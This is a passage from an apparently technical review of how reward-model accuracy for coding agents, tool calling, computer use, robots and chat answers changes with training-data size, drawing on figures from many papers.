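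Their training algorithm also weakens the link between calibration error and training. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for that task and divides by the standard deviation. If the score is the only reward, halving every score changes the calibration error but doesn't affect training. Training depends on the relative spacing of scores for attempts at the same task, which calibration error measures only indirectly.

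The main reinforcement-learning experiment added SWE-RM's score to a reward based on unit tests. The resulting agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained with tests alone. Another agent, trained with a poorly calibrated reward model that selected attempts about as well as SWE-RM, scored 15.0% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An agent trained on SWE-RM's scores alone scored 31.3%. The poorly calibrated model learned from 5,000 trajectories instead of 100,000, but its training data also had a different ratio of successful to failed attempts, covered only one collection of tasks, and included attempts by only one model. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of data size from the effects of these other differences, or the effect of calibration from that of AUC.

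*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It started from one 9-billion-parameter agent that solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified and varied the source of the reward used to train it. The agent stayed at 60.6% with DeepSWE's reward model and reached 62.0% with the paper's own, close to the 62.4% it reached with rewards from running the tests. On the paper's test set, DeepSWE's reward model had an AUC of 0.667 and the paper's own had 0.810, so the model that better distinguished good solutions from bad ones also produced the better agent, though by only seven tasks out of 500.

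AUC also depends heavily on the test set. The SWE-Gym model scores 0.776 on the Flash attempts but 0.610 on the SWE-bench Verified part of Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, so plotting AUCs from different papers against training-set size would not give a meaningful scaling curve.

### Success ratio, source and context length

Holding the total number of trajectories fixed, Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successes to failures. These are the results for Max:

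| Successes : failures | AUC | Calibration error | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Selection performance varies by 2.4 points, or 12 of 500 tasks, with no clear trend. Calibration error more than quadruples, and at the 1:8 ratio it exceeds the 0.481 reported for the model trained on only 500 examples.

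This is probably because a reward model that is unsure about an attempt gives it a score near the success rate in its training data, which is about 0.11 when only one example in nine is a success. Max succeeds 67% of the time, so such a score would be too low by about 0.56, close to the measured error of 0.541. The match is less close at the other ratios, but the general pattern is the same. A developer could correct much of this error without more training data by shifting all the scores upwards on a log-odds scale. The shift would preserve the ranking, so AUC and selection would not change. Calibration error is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model needs more data, unless the success rate in training matches the one in use.

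The source of the trajectories matters more for selection. For Flash, a reward model trained only on SWE-rebench reached 61.2% at best-of-32. Training only on SWE-smith, which includes many artificially inserted bugs, gave 58.4% but a lower calibration error (0.033 against 0.076). Training on SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym together also gave 61.2%. Shum and colleagues don't give the sizes of these training sets, but if the three-source set was larger, the additional trajectories didn't improve selection.

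Varying which agents produced the training attempts revealed another mismatch between AUC and selection. For judging Max, training on a mixture of Max's and Claude's attempts gave the highest AUC, 0.751, but the lowest best-of-32 result, 70.2%. Training on Max's attempts alone gave an AUC of 0.727 and a best-of-32 result of 71.0%.

Context length, the amount of text that the reward model can read at once, had the largest effect:

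| Context length (tokens) | Attempts it can score | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

These figures appear to be for Max, whose single attempts succeed 67.0% of the time. At 16,000 tokens the reward model can score almost none of the attempts, so 66.8% is the success rate without selection. The 7.6-point rise to 74.4% comes mostly from the model being able to process the attempts at all. More training data could not have produced that gain, and a data-size curve measured at 32,000 tokens would have looked flat because of the token limit alone.

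### SWE-Lego: 6,000 trajectories against 18,000

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 18,000 trajectories (5,000 successes and 13,000 failures) and again on a subset of 6,000. Their 8-billion-parameter agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. When the reward model chose among 16 candidates, the agent solved 49.6% with the larger training set and 47.6% with the smaller one. The gap widened as the number of candidates grew.

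That is 1.3 points per doubling, in a range where SWE-RM's selection was also still improving. The widening gap also fits the explanation about rare high scores. But two measurements can't show a curve's shape, because a straight line and many bending curves fit both. For example, selection could follow the saturation formula with a ceiling of 51.6%. It would then be 4.0 points below the ceiling at 6,000 trajectories and 2.0 points below at 18,000, so the distance would halve each time the data tripled.

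| Trajectories | Log-linear | Saturating at 51.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 18,000 | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| 54,000 | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| 162,000 | 53.6% | 51.1% |

Even a third measurement at 54,000 would separate the two by only one point, or five tasks.

The reward model's output format mattered more than tripling its training data. Tao and colleagues trained a second model on the same 18,000 trajectories to produce a number directly instead of a YES or NO. It reached 46.8% and levelled off as candidates were added, scoring lower than the YES-or-NO model trained on a third of the data. They suggest that predicting a word makes better use of what the language model learned in its original training. The reward model's size made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter agent. But for a 32-billion-parameter agent, a 30-billion-parameter reward model reached 58.8% and the 8-billion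 one 56.6%, possibly because a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to spot.

### Critics from 2026

Newer work has mostly changed what the reward model reads and how it learns. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) used about 119,000 trajectories, slightly more than SWE-RM, to train a 30-billion-parameter model that writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after the model trained on 10,390 trajectories with explanations by GPT-5.5. It then rose to 78% after reinforcement learning on the remaining 109,000, with a reward for each correct verdict.

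Successes made up 66% of the test set, so a model that always answered YES would score 66%. Averaging the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures corrects for this imbalance. By that measure, the model scored 65% after the first stage and 75% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The second stage changed the training method and increased the data more than tenfold, so the gain can't be attributed to data alone or used as a point on a scaling curve. Hu and Chong also found that the final model missed 36% of failures.

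A reward model can perform well with fewer training tasks if it is given more information. Zeng and colleagues trained theirs on attempts at 3,700 issues. It sees a reference patch, which is a known correct fix, and searches the code repository for evidence before judging. Its AUC was 0.810 with the search, up from 0.783 without it. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the test report, given the unit tests and a reference patch. Using this model to choose among eight attempts raised the agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. Neither method can be applied directly to a new bug, because nobody has written a reference patch for it yet.

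Benchmark trajectories may also be the wrong data for judging everyday work. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working with real users. Reward models trained only on benchmark attempts predicted real outcomes with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Training on 4,266 labels for how much of the agent's code survived in the final version gave consistently better discrimination than training on nearly twice as many labels (8,203) for whether developers accepted a set of changes, probably because one accepted set can include both good and bad work by the agent.

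In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) scored single actions instead of whole attempts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 labelled actions and used it to decide when an agent should consider alternatives. The agent, MiniMax-M2.7, solved 75.5% of SWE-bench Verified without help, 76.9% with the untrained model and 77.2% with the trained one. The difference between the untrained and trained models is smaller than the variation between runs. But training reduced the share of steps at which the model triggered alternatives from 12.6% to 3.4%, which cut the additional cost from 20% to 9%.

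## Tool calling, computer use and robots

When the coding experiments changed the amount of training data, they usually also changed its mix of agents, tasks or failures. In one study of tool calling, accuracy fell when the training set grew past a certain size, possibly because the mix changed. A tool call is a request that software can execute, such as a flight search with a departure city, a destination and a date. The language model must choose the right function and fill in its arguments correctly.

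### Turning rule-based scores into preference pairs

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, trained ToolRM, a family of reward models, without human labels. They took conversations from seven public tool-calling datasets, cut each one off just before an assistant response, and had five language models each write a response at that point. The original response served as the reference.

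A simple rule then scores each new response. The score is zero if the response makes a different number of calls from the reference or repeats a call. Otherwise the rule matches each reference call with the most similar call to the same function and computes

similarity = identical arguments / distinct argument names in the two calls

The response's score is the average over all reference calls. Suppose the reference searches for flights from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 May. A response with the wrong date gets two of three arguments right and scores 0.67. A response that gets all three right but adds a cabin class scores 3/4, or 0.75.

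Li and colleagues drop a request if every response to it is perfect, because there is nothing to compare, or if none is, because the reference may be wrong. Any two remaining responses to the same request can form a preference pair if their scores differ, with the higher-scoring one as the right choice. In the flight example, the response with the unrequested cabin class scores higher than the one with the wrong date, although neither is perfect. These labels are easy to produce, but they measure resemblance to the reference, so a different call that would have worked equally well gets a lower score.

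An earlier version of the reward model learned to predict the scores directly. Li and colleagues found that it reproduced the distribution of scores in the training data instead of learning to analyse the calls, so they switched to comparing pairs of responses. The final model reads the conversation and two responses, writes a critique of both and names the better one. It learns without example critiques. During training, it writes eight critiques for each pair, and each critique earns a reward of 1 if it names the right response and 0 otherwise. As in Shum and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

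If six of the eight critiques are right, each of the six gets about 0.58 and becomes more probable, while each of the two wrong ones gets −1.73 and becomes less probable. If a pair is so easy that all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, and the computation used on that pair doesn't improve the model.

The test consists of 2,983 pairs from a function-calling benchmark excluded from the training data. The model judges each pair in both orders and must choose correctly both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Training on 30,000 pairs (500 of them set aside for validation) raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 57.59% to 71.87%, weighted by the number of pairs in each category. None of the frontier models that Li and colleagues prompted as judges scored as high.

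The improvement in actual tool calls was much smaller. On 823 other tasks, accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher (about 11 more tasks) when the trained model chose among 16 responses than when the untrained model did.

### Why accuracy peaked at 30,000 pairs

Li and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 10,000 to 40,000 pairs. Accuracy was highest at 30,000, so the last 10,000 pairs appear to have made the model worse. They attribute the drop to how they select pairs. They measure a pair's complexity by adding the number of calls in the reference to the number of arguments, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 for the flight search. They group the pairs by source dataset and by the gap between the two scores, then draw as evenly as possible from the groups, taking the most complex pairs in each group first. A larger set has to include simpler pairs, so its average complexity is lower.

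Another experiment supports the idea that the selection of pairs matters. With the total fixed at 30,000, replacing the sampler with random selection cut weighted accuracy from 71.87% to 67.24% and average complexity from 5.83 to 4.43.

A rough calculation suggests that a small drop in average complexity could hide the benefit of more data. If complexity explained the entire 4.6-point loss, each unit of average complexity would account for 3.3 points. If doubling the data at constant complexity added two points, going from 30,000 to 40,000 pairs (0.42 doublings) would add 0.8 points. A drop in average complexity from 5.83 to 5.58 would cancel that gain, and would occur if the additional 10,000 pairs averaged about 4.8.

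However, random selection also disturbs the balance between source datasets and between large and small score gaps, so complexity may account for only part of the loss. Complexity also explains a plateau in accuracy better than a decline. Under the published algorithm, the set of 40,000 pairs adds simpler pairs but keeps nearly all of the set of 30,000, and it isn't obvious why the additions should reduce accuracy.

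Other causes are possible. As the smaller groups run out, the additional pairs come from the larger groups, which makes the set less balanced. The model also gets about 80 more updates with the larger set, since each run goes through its data once in batches of 128. The decline could also be noise, because the standard error on 2,983 pairs is about 0.8 points at 70% accuracy, and Li and colleagues mention no repeated training runs.

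Whatever caused the decline, the peak is poor evidence that accuracy had saturated. A developer who assumed it had would stop collecting data, even though another 10,000 complex pairs might have helped. Shum and colleagues reduced this problem for coding agents by sampling their smaller training sets uniformly from the same pool.

### Two larger tool-calling datasets

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, used the same name for a different family of reward models, trained on 180,000 pairs. Each pair contains a correct call and an incorrect one made by one of 11 language models. They kept only one incorrect call per query, so the examples overlap less than AgentRM's, which included about 29 states per task. Their reward model gives each call a number, r, and training fits these numbers to

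P(correct call preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(incorrect) − r(correct)))

If the correct call scores 2 points higher, for example, that corresponds to a probability of 88%. The main experiments compare reward models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all trained on the full 180,000 pairs, so they don't show how accuracy grows with data.

Agarwal and colleagues did vary the amount of data used to fine-tune a tool-calling agent, and used their reward model to select some of it:

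| Fine-tuning data | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0 |
| 8,000 random examples | 58.4 |
| All 16,000 examples | 61.0 |
| The 8,000 that the reward model scored highest | 62.5 |

Training on a selected half of the data instead of a random half added 4.1 points, while doubling the random half added 2.6. The 4.1-point gain comes entirely from two API-Bank tests, where training on the random half had lowered the agent's scores by 18 and 12 points. On the other four benchmarks, the selected half did slightly worse on average than the random half. Selection seems to have prevented damage on one kind of task rather than improved the agent in general.

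They also provide evidence that pairwise accuracy can usefully replace tests that need more computation. Across 11 reward models, accuracy on their benchmark of 1,500 pairs had an average correlation of 0.84 with task performance when the reward model chose among 32 responses. These models differed greatly in quality, so the correlation is weaker evidence about small differences, such as those between neighbouring points on a data-scaling curve. The correlation can also hide losses on some tasks. For one 8-billion-parameter agent, selection with the largest reward model raised scores on single-turn tasks but lowered multi-turn accuracy from 67.0% to 61.6%.

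In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) released a far larger set of about 4.5 million pairs, but did not train a reward model on it. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts an agent to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. They trained four agents, each on a different slice of at most 50,000 pairs, and did not compare training-set sizes. Together, the slices make up less than 5% of the dataset.

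The four runs do show how much accuracy can vary between training sets of the same size. All four used the same starting model, settings and random seed, but their overall accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 37.6%, slightly below the untrained model's 37.8%. The choice of which 50,000 pairs to train on could therefore change accuracy by a full percentage point. If doubling the data has a smaller effect than that, one run at each size won't be enough to detect it.

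Researchers also disagree on what counts as an error. Pötzsch and colleagues include a pair in which the rejected call differs from the preferred one only in using "USD" where the tool's definition has "usd". Li and colleagues' scoring rule ignores capitalization, so these two calls would tie and form no pair. A reward model trained under one rule and tested under the other would make mistakes that more data of the same kind could not correct.

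### Computer use: 53,000 recordings at one size

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained reward models to evaluate from screenshots, one per step, whether an agent operating a desktop or phone had followed its instruction. The models don't receive the agent's reasoning or commands, so they can evaluate agents of very different designs.

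The training set has about 53,000 recordings from three sources. About 23,000 show people doing tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, and 7,000 come from a dataset covering several platforms. The other 23,000 show 30 agents attempting 361 tasks, or about 64 attempts per task. Nearly all the recordings in the first two sources were successes. To create failed examples, Song and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write instructions that would make sense on the same screen but did not match what happened in the recording.

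The table shows accuracy on 789 held-out recordings for two model sizes, before and after training.

| Test recordings | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, agents | 76.2% | 77.8% | 71.4% | 82.5% |
| Ubuntu, people | 72.5% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 84.0% |
| Mac and Windows | 74.5% | 90.0% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Android | 68.5% | 72.5% | 64.5% | 83.5% |
| All | 72.9% | 80.1% | 67.7% | 84.7% |

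Both models improved least on agents' attempts on Ubuntu, the category with real agent failures. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points there, or about three recordings. Real failures may be harder to recognise than mismatched instructions, or 64 attempts at the same task may teach a model much less than attempts at 64 different tasks. A developer would want to know which explanation is right before deciding whether to collect more failures or more tasks.

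Song and colleagues report results for only one training-set size. Their additional experiments vary the image resolution and the method for discarding redundant parts of the screen. Doubling the resolution from 360 to 720 lines, with redundant parts removed to save memory, raised the larger model's accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7% on the same recordings. As with context length for coding agents, more examples won't help a reward model much if its input doesn't show the decisive detail.

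### ReQueST: agent performance levels off after 250 sketches

Researchers ran a small data-scaling experiment on simulated bodies before language-model agents were common. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an agent without letting it make dangerous mistakes. The agent moves through a three-dimensional arena and tries to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it can fall off the edge of the arena.

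The ReQueST method trains two models. The dynamics model learns from recordings of people exploring the arena and predicts what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. It serves as a simulator in which falling off the edge does no harm. The reward model learns from reward sketches. To make a sketch, a person watches a short clip generated by the simulator and uses the mouse to draw a curve showing how good each moment is, from −1 to 1. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and drops below zero near the edge. Each sketch labels dozens of frames.

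The agent plans by trying 128 random action sequences in the simulator, each 100 steps long. It picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first 50 actions in the real arena, and then plans again.

Training the dynamics model took 160 hours of human exploration, and training the reward model took 700 sketches, made in 10 hours. The resulting agent ate two apples on average, while an agent moving at random ate one. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent ate all three apples but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning.

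Rahtz and colleagues then retrained each model on smaller datasets. The dynamics model's prediction error followed a power law across 19 dataset sizes, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same fraction. For the reward model, they measured how many apples the agent ate, which seemed to level off after roughly 250 sketches, or about three and a half hours of drawing.

These two results are not directly comparable, because one measures a model's error and the other measures an agent's performance. The reward model may have kept improving after 250 sketches without helping the agent. Since the agent still missed an apple on average, something else was probably limiting its performance, such as errors in the simulator or the simple planning method.

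The form of the labels also mattered. When people marked moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. Sketches avoided this problem because they also rewarded getting closer to an apple.

### Why reward error can fall faster than dynamics error

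A recent theoretical paper helps to explain how an agent can stop improving while its reward model does not. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, studied agents that, like the one in ReQueST, rely on a learned simulator and a learned reward model. They derived a limit on the difference between the reward an agent collects in the real environment and in the learned one:

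difference ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors of the reward and dynamics models, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The factor C is usually large because one wrong prediction puts the agent in the wrong place for all the later ones:

C = γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))]

The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the dynamics, the reward and the agent's action can change when their inputs change slightly. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and the other two equal to 1, C is 180, while the factor for reward errors is 10. The formula holds only if γ L_f (1 + L_π) is below 1. In tests, it typically overstated the real difference by a factor of about 65.

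They also measured how quickly the two errors shrink with more data. The test environment was synthetic: two fixed neural networks with random weights determined what happened next and what reward the agent received. Models with the same architecture then tried to learn these rules from N examples. The fitted curves for the average squared error were

reward error = 90.4 × N^(−0.96)

dynamics error = 0.34 × N^(−0.11)

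Doubling the data cuts the reward error by 49% but the dynamics error by only 7%. Halving the dynamics error would take about 550 times as much data. Timor and colleagues note that a reward is one number, while the dynamics model must predict a whole state. They also note that the exact exponents depend on the networks and the environment.

A fast-improving reward model can make an agent's performance curve flatten early. Suppose an agent eats one apple fewer than the maximum, losing 0.2 apples to reward errors and 0.8 to dynamics errors, and each loss is proportional to its error. Doubling the reward data would recover about 0.1 apples, and doubling it again would recover another 0.05. A chart of apples eaten would seem to plateau even though the reward model's error was still following its power law.

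Their theorem on dividing a budget between the two kinds of data can be written as

spending on rewards / spending on dynamics = (0.96 × loss from reward errors) / (0.11 × loss from dynamics errors)

If both kinds of error harm the agent's performance equally, the best plan is to spend about nine times as much on reward labels as on dynamics data, because reward error falls faster. As reward error shrinks, the balance shifts towards dynamics data. In ReQueST, people spent 16 times as long on dynamics data as on reward labels. With these exponents, that split would be ideal only if dynamics errors harmed performance about 140 times as much as reward errors. The exponents come from a very different environment, so this is only a rough indication.

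The reward curve also comes from unusually favourable conditions. The labels had no noise, and the reward model had the same architecture as the network that produced the rewards, so it could in principle learn those rewards perfectly. Human labels and unit tests contain errors, and a language model judging a long attempt has a much harder task.

Noise in the rewards isn't always serious, though. Timor and colleagues prove that, for a basic reinforcement-learning method, random reward errors that average to zero do not change the expected direction of learning. These errors make each update less precise, but more attempts reduce that effect. Systematic errors, such as always overrating a certain kind of failure, remain even with more attempts.

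### RoboReward and Robometer: from reward accuracy to robot learning

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a reward model's accuracy affects what a robot learns. Their reward models score a robot's progress from 1 to 5 based on a video of its attempt. On three simulated tasks, they took copies of one reward model from different stages of its training, measured each copy's average distance from the correct score, and used each to train a robot controller. More accurate copies generally produced better controllers, with a correlation of 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in the controllers' performance.

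This connects reward error to learning but doesn't show how reward error changes with the amount of data, because the copies differed in training progress, not dataset size. Lee and colleagues then trained models on 45,000 scored episodes from real robots. Most existing recordings were successes, so the team created examples of failure by changing the instruction or cutting the video short.

For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Their reward model learns to estimate progress in successful attempts and to pick the better of two attempts. They evaluate it with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a tau of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

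| Training | Tau, simulated tasks | Tau, new real-world scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful attempts | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Plus comparisons between attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Plus failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |

In the simulated experiment, the last step added 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes, slightly more than doubling the data, and raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by about 9 percentage points. These were the model's first real failures, so adding another 1,929 successes instead might have helped much less. The comparisons in the middle row required no new recordings and still added about 5 points in simulation and 11 in the real-world scenes.

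Liang and colleagues also trained their model on RoboReward's data. In new scenes, tau was 0.55 with that data and 0.64 with the full set of one million episodes. If the smaller set had 45,000 episodes, the data grew by about 4.5 doublings and the share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 4.5 points, or about one point per doubling. The larger set also had more kinds of robots and failures, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone.

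A second measure, the correlation between predicted reward and elapsed time in successful videos, barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.94. It was already close to its maximum of 1. The reward model was still getting better at telling good attempts from bad ones, but this measure alone would suggest that more data had stopped helping.

Better ranking also helped robots learn. In two simulated tasks, controllers learned fastest with the reward model trained on failures. On a real robot, reinforcement learning with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, a systematic error that more attempts cannot average out.

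The benefit of a given amount of data also depends on the model's earlier training. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same 11,000 trajectories of robot failures and corrections. After fine-tuning, a general vision-language model reached a tau of 0.10, barely better than guessing. Robometer, which is built on the same vision-language model, scored 0.44 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after.

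## Reward models for chat, mathematics and code answers

A language model writes a chat reply, a solution to a mathematics problem or a short program as a single answer, with no outside response along the way. People can compare two such answers fairly quickly, and web forums hold millions of answers with votes attached. Researchers have therefore trained reward models for single answers on up to 15 million comparisons, about 40 times the number of states in AgentRM's largest training set. Their results give some idea of how reward-model accuracy in agent tasks might change with more training data.

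### One point per doubling, after a slow start

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters to predict the choices. For the helpfulness data, about 96,000 comparisons, they fitted

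accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They don't state the base of the logarithm. Elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm (in base 10 it would be 1.8), so the same base presumably applies here. Doubling the data then adds

0.015 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0104,

or about one percentage point of pairwise accuracy, and doubling the parameters adds half a point. At that rate, going from 72% to 80% would take about 200 times as much data, or 17 million comparisons.

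Producing the curve took little compute because Bai and colleagues ran each model through the data once and tested it along the way. A model's accuracy after its first 20,000 comparisons serves as an estimate for a model trained on only 20,000. Because the points on such a curve share the same starting model and data order, a smooth curve is little evidence of how much separate training runs would differ.

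The formula also failed on a second dataset, a public collection of comparisons between summaries, where the behaviour changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model generated the data. Even in their own data, the trend was less regular when they mixed the helpfulness comparisons with comparisons about harmful replies.

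Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked at smaller datasets. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the trained models did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, the larger models did not need much less data to do clearly better than chance, but the researchers warn that this contradicts some of their other findings and may be a quirk of the setup.

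Four times as much new data raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once left it unchanged. The slow start was therefore not simply due to too few training steps.

Bai's formula would give a 3-billion-parameter model 64% accuracy after 2,000 comparisons, which is well above chance. But Bai's models had a head start because they had already trained on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, while Gao's started from ordinary language models. A threshold of 2,000 comparisons therefore does not hold for all reward models. Shum and colleagues' coding reward models were still unreliable after training on several thousand trajectories.

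Gao and colleagues also fitted the gold score gained by choosing the best of n answers:

R = αd − βd², with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally write. The first term is the benefit of selection, and the second is the damage from picking answers that the reward model overrates. More training data raised the gold score and reduced the damage, although α and β changed less smoothly with data size than with model size.

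Suppose α is 1 and more data cuts β from 0.2 to 0.1. The best-of-5 score then rises from 0.74 to 0.82, and the best-of-1,000 score rises from 1.25 to 1.84, a gain about seven times as large.

### WorldPM: 15 million comparisons, three kinds of test

The longest data range belongs to Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, without repeating any, and followed the loss on 12 test sets. For each test pair, the loss is

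−ln P(better answer preferred),

so it is 0.69 for a coin flip and close to zero for a confident, correct choice.

| Test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: answers with planted errors, or well written but off the point | falls | falls | falls |
| Objective: mathematics, code, knowledge, following instructions | no improvement | falls weakly on some sets, rises on harder ones | falls on all six sets |
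| Subjective: preferences of people or of GPT-4 | no clear trend | no clear trend | no clear trend |

Where more data reduced the loss, the loss fell roughly as a power law. On the two code tests, the effect of more data depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on one set of short programming problems, MBPP-Plus, but got worse on another, HumanEvalPack. The largest model improved on both.

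The loss can fall without accuracy rising. If the better answer already scores 2 points higher and the gap grows to 3, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.05, but the model ranks the pair correctly in both cases. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when accuracy has nearly stopped rising. It can also rise because the score gap widens on pairs the model already ranks incorrectly.

The subjective results are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues think style is partly responsible. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and models that labelled the tests seem to favour long, heavily formatted answers. When they corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective sets, but more training data still didn't help. They leave the reason open, but suspect that StackExchange voters and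 the test labellers have different preferences about more than style. If so, training on more StackExchange votes would teach the model preferences that the test labellers don't share.

Answer length also affected the accuracy curve on StackExchange. When the better answer was longer, the model was right 82% of the time very early in training and stayed near that level. When the better answer was shorter, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data. The rise in overall accuracy therefore came mainly from cases where length was a misleading cue. A coding or web agent's attempts probably contain similar cues (a very long attempt has often gone wrong), and accuracy would level off early on a test set where those cues usually identify the better attempt.

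Even for a single reward model, the amount of training data at which gains stop depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues generated 256 answers to each prompt in two chat benchmarks and used the 72-billion-parameter model to select the best. The selected answers were best after 0.6 million training pairs on Alpaca Eval, but kept improving until 10 million on Arena Hard. Both benchmarks use a language model to grade the selected answers, but only Arena Hard's instructions ask for concise answers, which the reward model had come to score more highly.

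After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the model having learned a better way to represent preferences. Only a quarter of a doubling of the data remained by then, so it is unclear whether the slope changed afterwards.

### Does a larger model learn more from the same data?

Bai's formula adds the terms for model size and data size, which implies that doubling the data helps a small model as much as a large one. WorldPM's objective tests contradict this, since the smallest model gained nothing on them from 15 million pairs. Gao's larger models also improved faster once they were past the slow start.

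In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a larger reward model chose correct mathematics solutions more often than a smaller one. They trained reward models of 7 and 72 billion parameters on 356,000 problems, each with six solutions by various language models. In their main test, the reward models chose among eight solutions to each problem. The larger model chose correctly 69.5% of the time and the smaller one 67.4%, compared with 65.0% for taking the most common answer and 77.2% for an oracle, which picks a correct solution whenever there is one. The larger model therefore closed 37% of the gap between the most common answer and the oracle, and the smaller one 20%.

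Nearly two thirds of the difference between the two models comes from two university-level test sets, while on grade-school problems they are half a point apart. This fits the idea that model size limits how much a model can learn from labels. A label marks which solution was right, but a model that lacks the underlying chemistry or physics is unlikely to learn it from labels alone. However, the comparison is between final scores, so it shows that the larger model ends higher, but not that it learned more from each additional problem.

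A reward model's training before it receives any preference labels can matter more than its size. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, first trained reward models to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, which requires no human judgement. Their 7-billion-parameter model then beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points in preference tests. They also report a power law, which relates performance to computation rather than to the number of labelled examples.

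### Generative reward models and training length

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varies the size of the reward model, the size of the model trained with it, and the length of training, but not the size of the dataset.

The closest thing to a curve of accuracy against training data comes from a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories. It was trained on labels from a 32-billion-parameter judge, which had learned from Reddit votes. Raychev and colleagues tested the smaller judge every 50 steps of reinforcement learning. The middle row of the table assumes that this run used their usual 16 comparisons per step.

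| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons seen | 0 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

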